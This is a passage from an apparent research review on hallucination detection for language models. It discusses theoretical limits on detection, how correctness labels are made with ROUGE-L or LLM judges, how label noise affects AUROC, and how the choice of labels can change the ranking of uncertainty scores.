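Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true examples is possible for exactly those lists of worlds where the real world can be identified from true examples. If the real world can be identified, a detector can check the model's statements against it. To prove the converse, they treat each possible world as a language model and run the detector on it. A world that lacks some true statement is ruled out when that statement appears. A world that contains all the true statements and some false ones is a hallucinating model, so the detector eventually rejects it. The first world on the list that passes both tests is the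 real one. Earlier work by Gold and Angluin showed that identification is impossible for most lists of interest.

Detection is always possible with labelled false examples. The adversary must eventually present every statement, labelled true or false, so any false statement that the model can output will appear. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it sees one.

We can infer little from either result about how well a practical detector will work. The impossible task is to decide whether a model can ever output a falsehood, and a model that does so once in a trillion answers counts the same as one that always does. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on individual answers would not contradict the theorem. Karbasi and colleagues argue that real detection should be even harder, because their setting has no noisy data, no ambiguous statements and no limits on computing power. But their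 standard of success is far stricter than any user needs.

The positive result is weak in a different way, because the detector only looks up labels and so learns nothing about statements that nobody has labelled. There is also no limit on how long it may take to find a false statement, and until it finds one, it makes the same reports about a hallucinating model as about a truthful one. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples are needed and what happens when some labels are wrong.

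### How the labels are made

Wrong labels are a practical problem for truth anchoring and for every AUROC that researchers report. Few researchers can afford to have people check thousands of answers, so most use an automatic method. One option is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the listed right answer. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) counts an answer as right if it scores at least 0.5. The other common option is to show a language model the question and both answers, and ask whether the new answer is correct. *DRIFT* (2026) uses GPT-4o this way, on the grounds that string matching is unreliable.

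Janiak and colleagues compared a GPT-4o-mini judge and ROUGE-L with the judgments of three human annotators on 200 answers. The agreement score was 0.72 for the GPT-4o-mini judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. Both scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed.

The choice of labels can change which score looks best. Perplexity is based on the probabilities of an answer's tokens, while Eigenscore and effective rank measure how spread out the model's internal representations are. All figures in the table are AUROCs.

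| Score | Mistral 7B, NQ-Open: ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, NQ-Open: judge | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA: ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |

For Mistral, effective rank performs best of these scores with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy performs best with a judge's labels. Perplexity's AUROC falls by 31% of its original value. The paper reports this fall as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. For Llama on TriviaQA, the judge's labels raised the AUROC of two of the four scores.

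Answer length explains some of the difference. A long answer has a low ROUGE-L score even if it is right, so any uncertainty score that rises with length will seem to detect errors. Janiak and colleagues found that simple statistics of answer length could rival semantic entropy.

Their judge also had a third category, refusals, which they counted as hallucinations, so "I don't know" was treated the same as an invented birthday. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed also gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

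Random labelling errors are less harmful than systematic ones. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if each label flips with probability p, the AUROC becomes

AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of labels flipped, 0.85 falls to 0.78. This assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the same rate of flipping lowers 0.85 to 0.67, because half the answers labelled wrong are actually right. In each case, every score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough data their order doesn't change.

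Systematic labelling errors can change how scores rank, and a researcher could exploit this by choosing the labelling method that suits a favoured score. When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged results over several judges, perplexity was among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases. With the most favourable labels, it was in the top three in 44.4%. Even answer length, used as a score, was in the top three in 56% of cases with its most favourable labels, up from 31%.

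A judge that follows the listed answers perfectly can still be wrong if the list is incomplete. One SciQ question asks which model of the atom people often call the planetary model. The listed answer is the Bohr model, so "Rutherford model" counts as wrong, although people also commonly call Rutherford's model the planetary model. Srey and colleagues present this as a success for truth anchoring, which lowered the confidence in "Rutherford model" from 0.69 to 0.27, but the method matched the label better only by lowering its confidence in a correct answer.

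Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend tasks where a program can check the answer exactly, such as code and mathematics. For other questions, they suggest averaging the AUROC over several judge models and prompts. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. The calibrated entropy score's advantage of 0.001 over average entropy is far smaller than this variation. However, both scores used the same labels, so some of the judge's errors would affect them equally.
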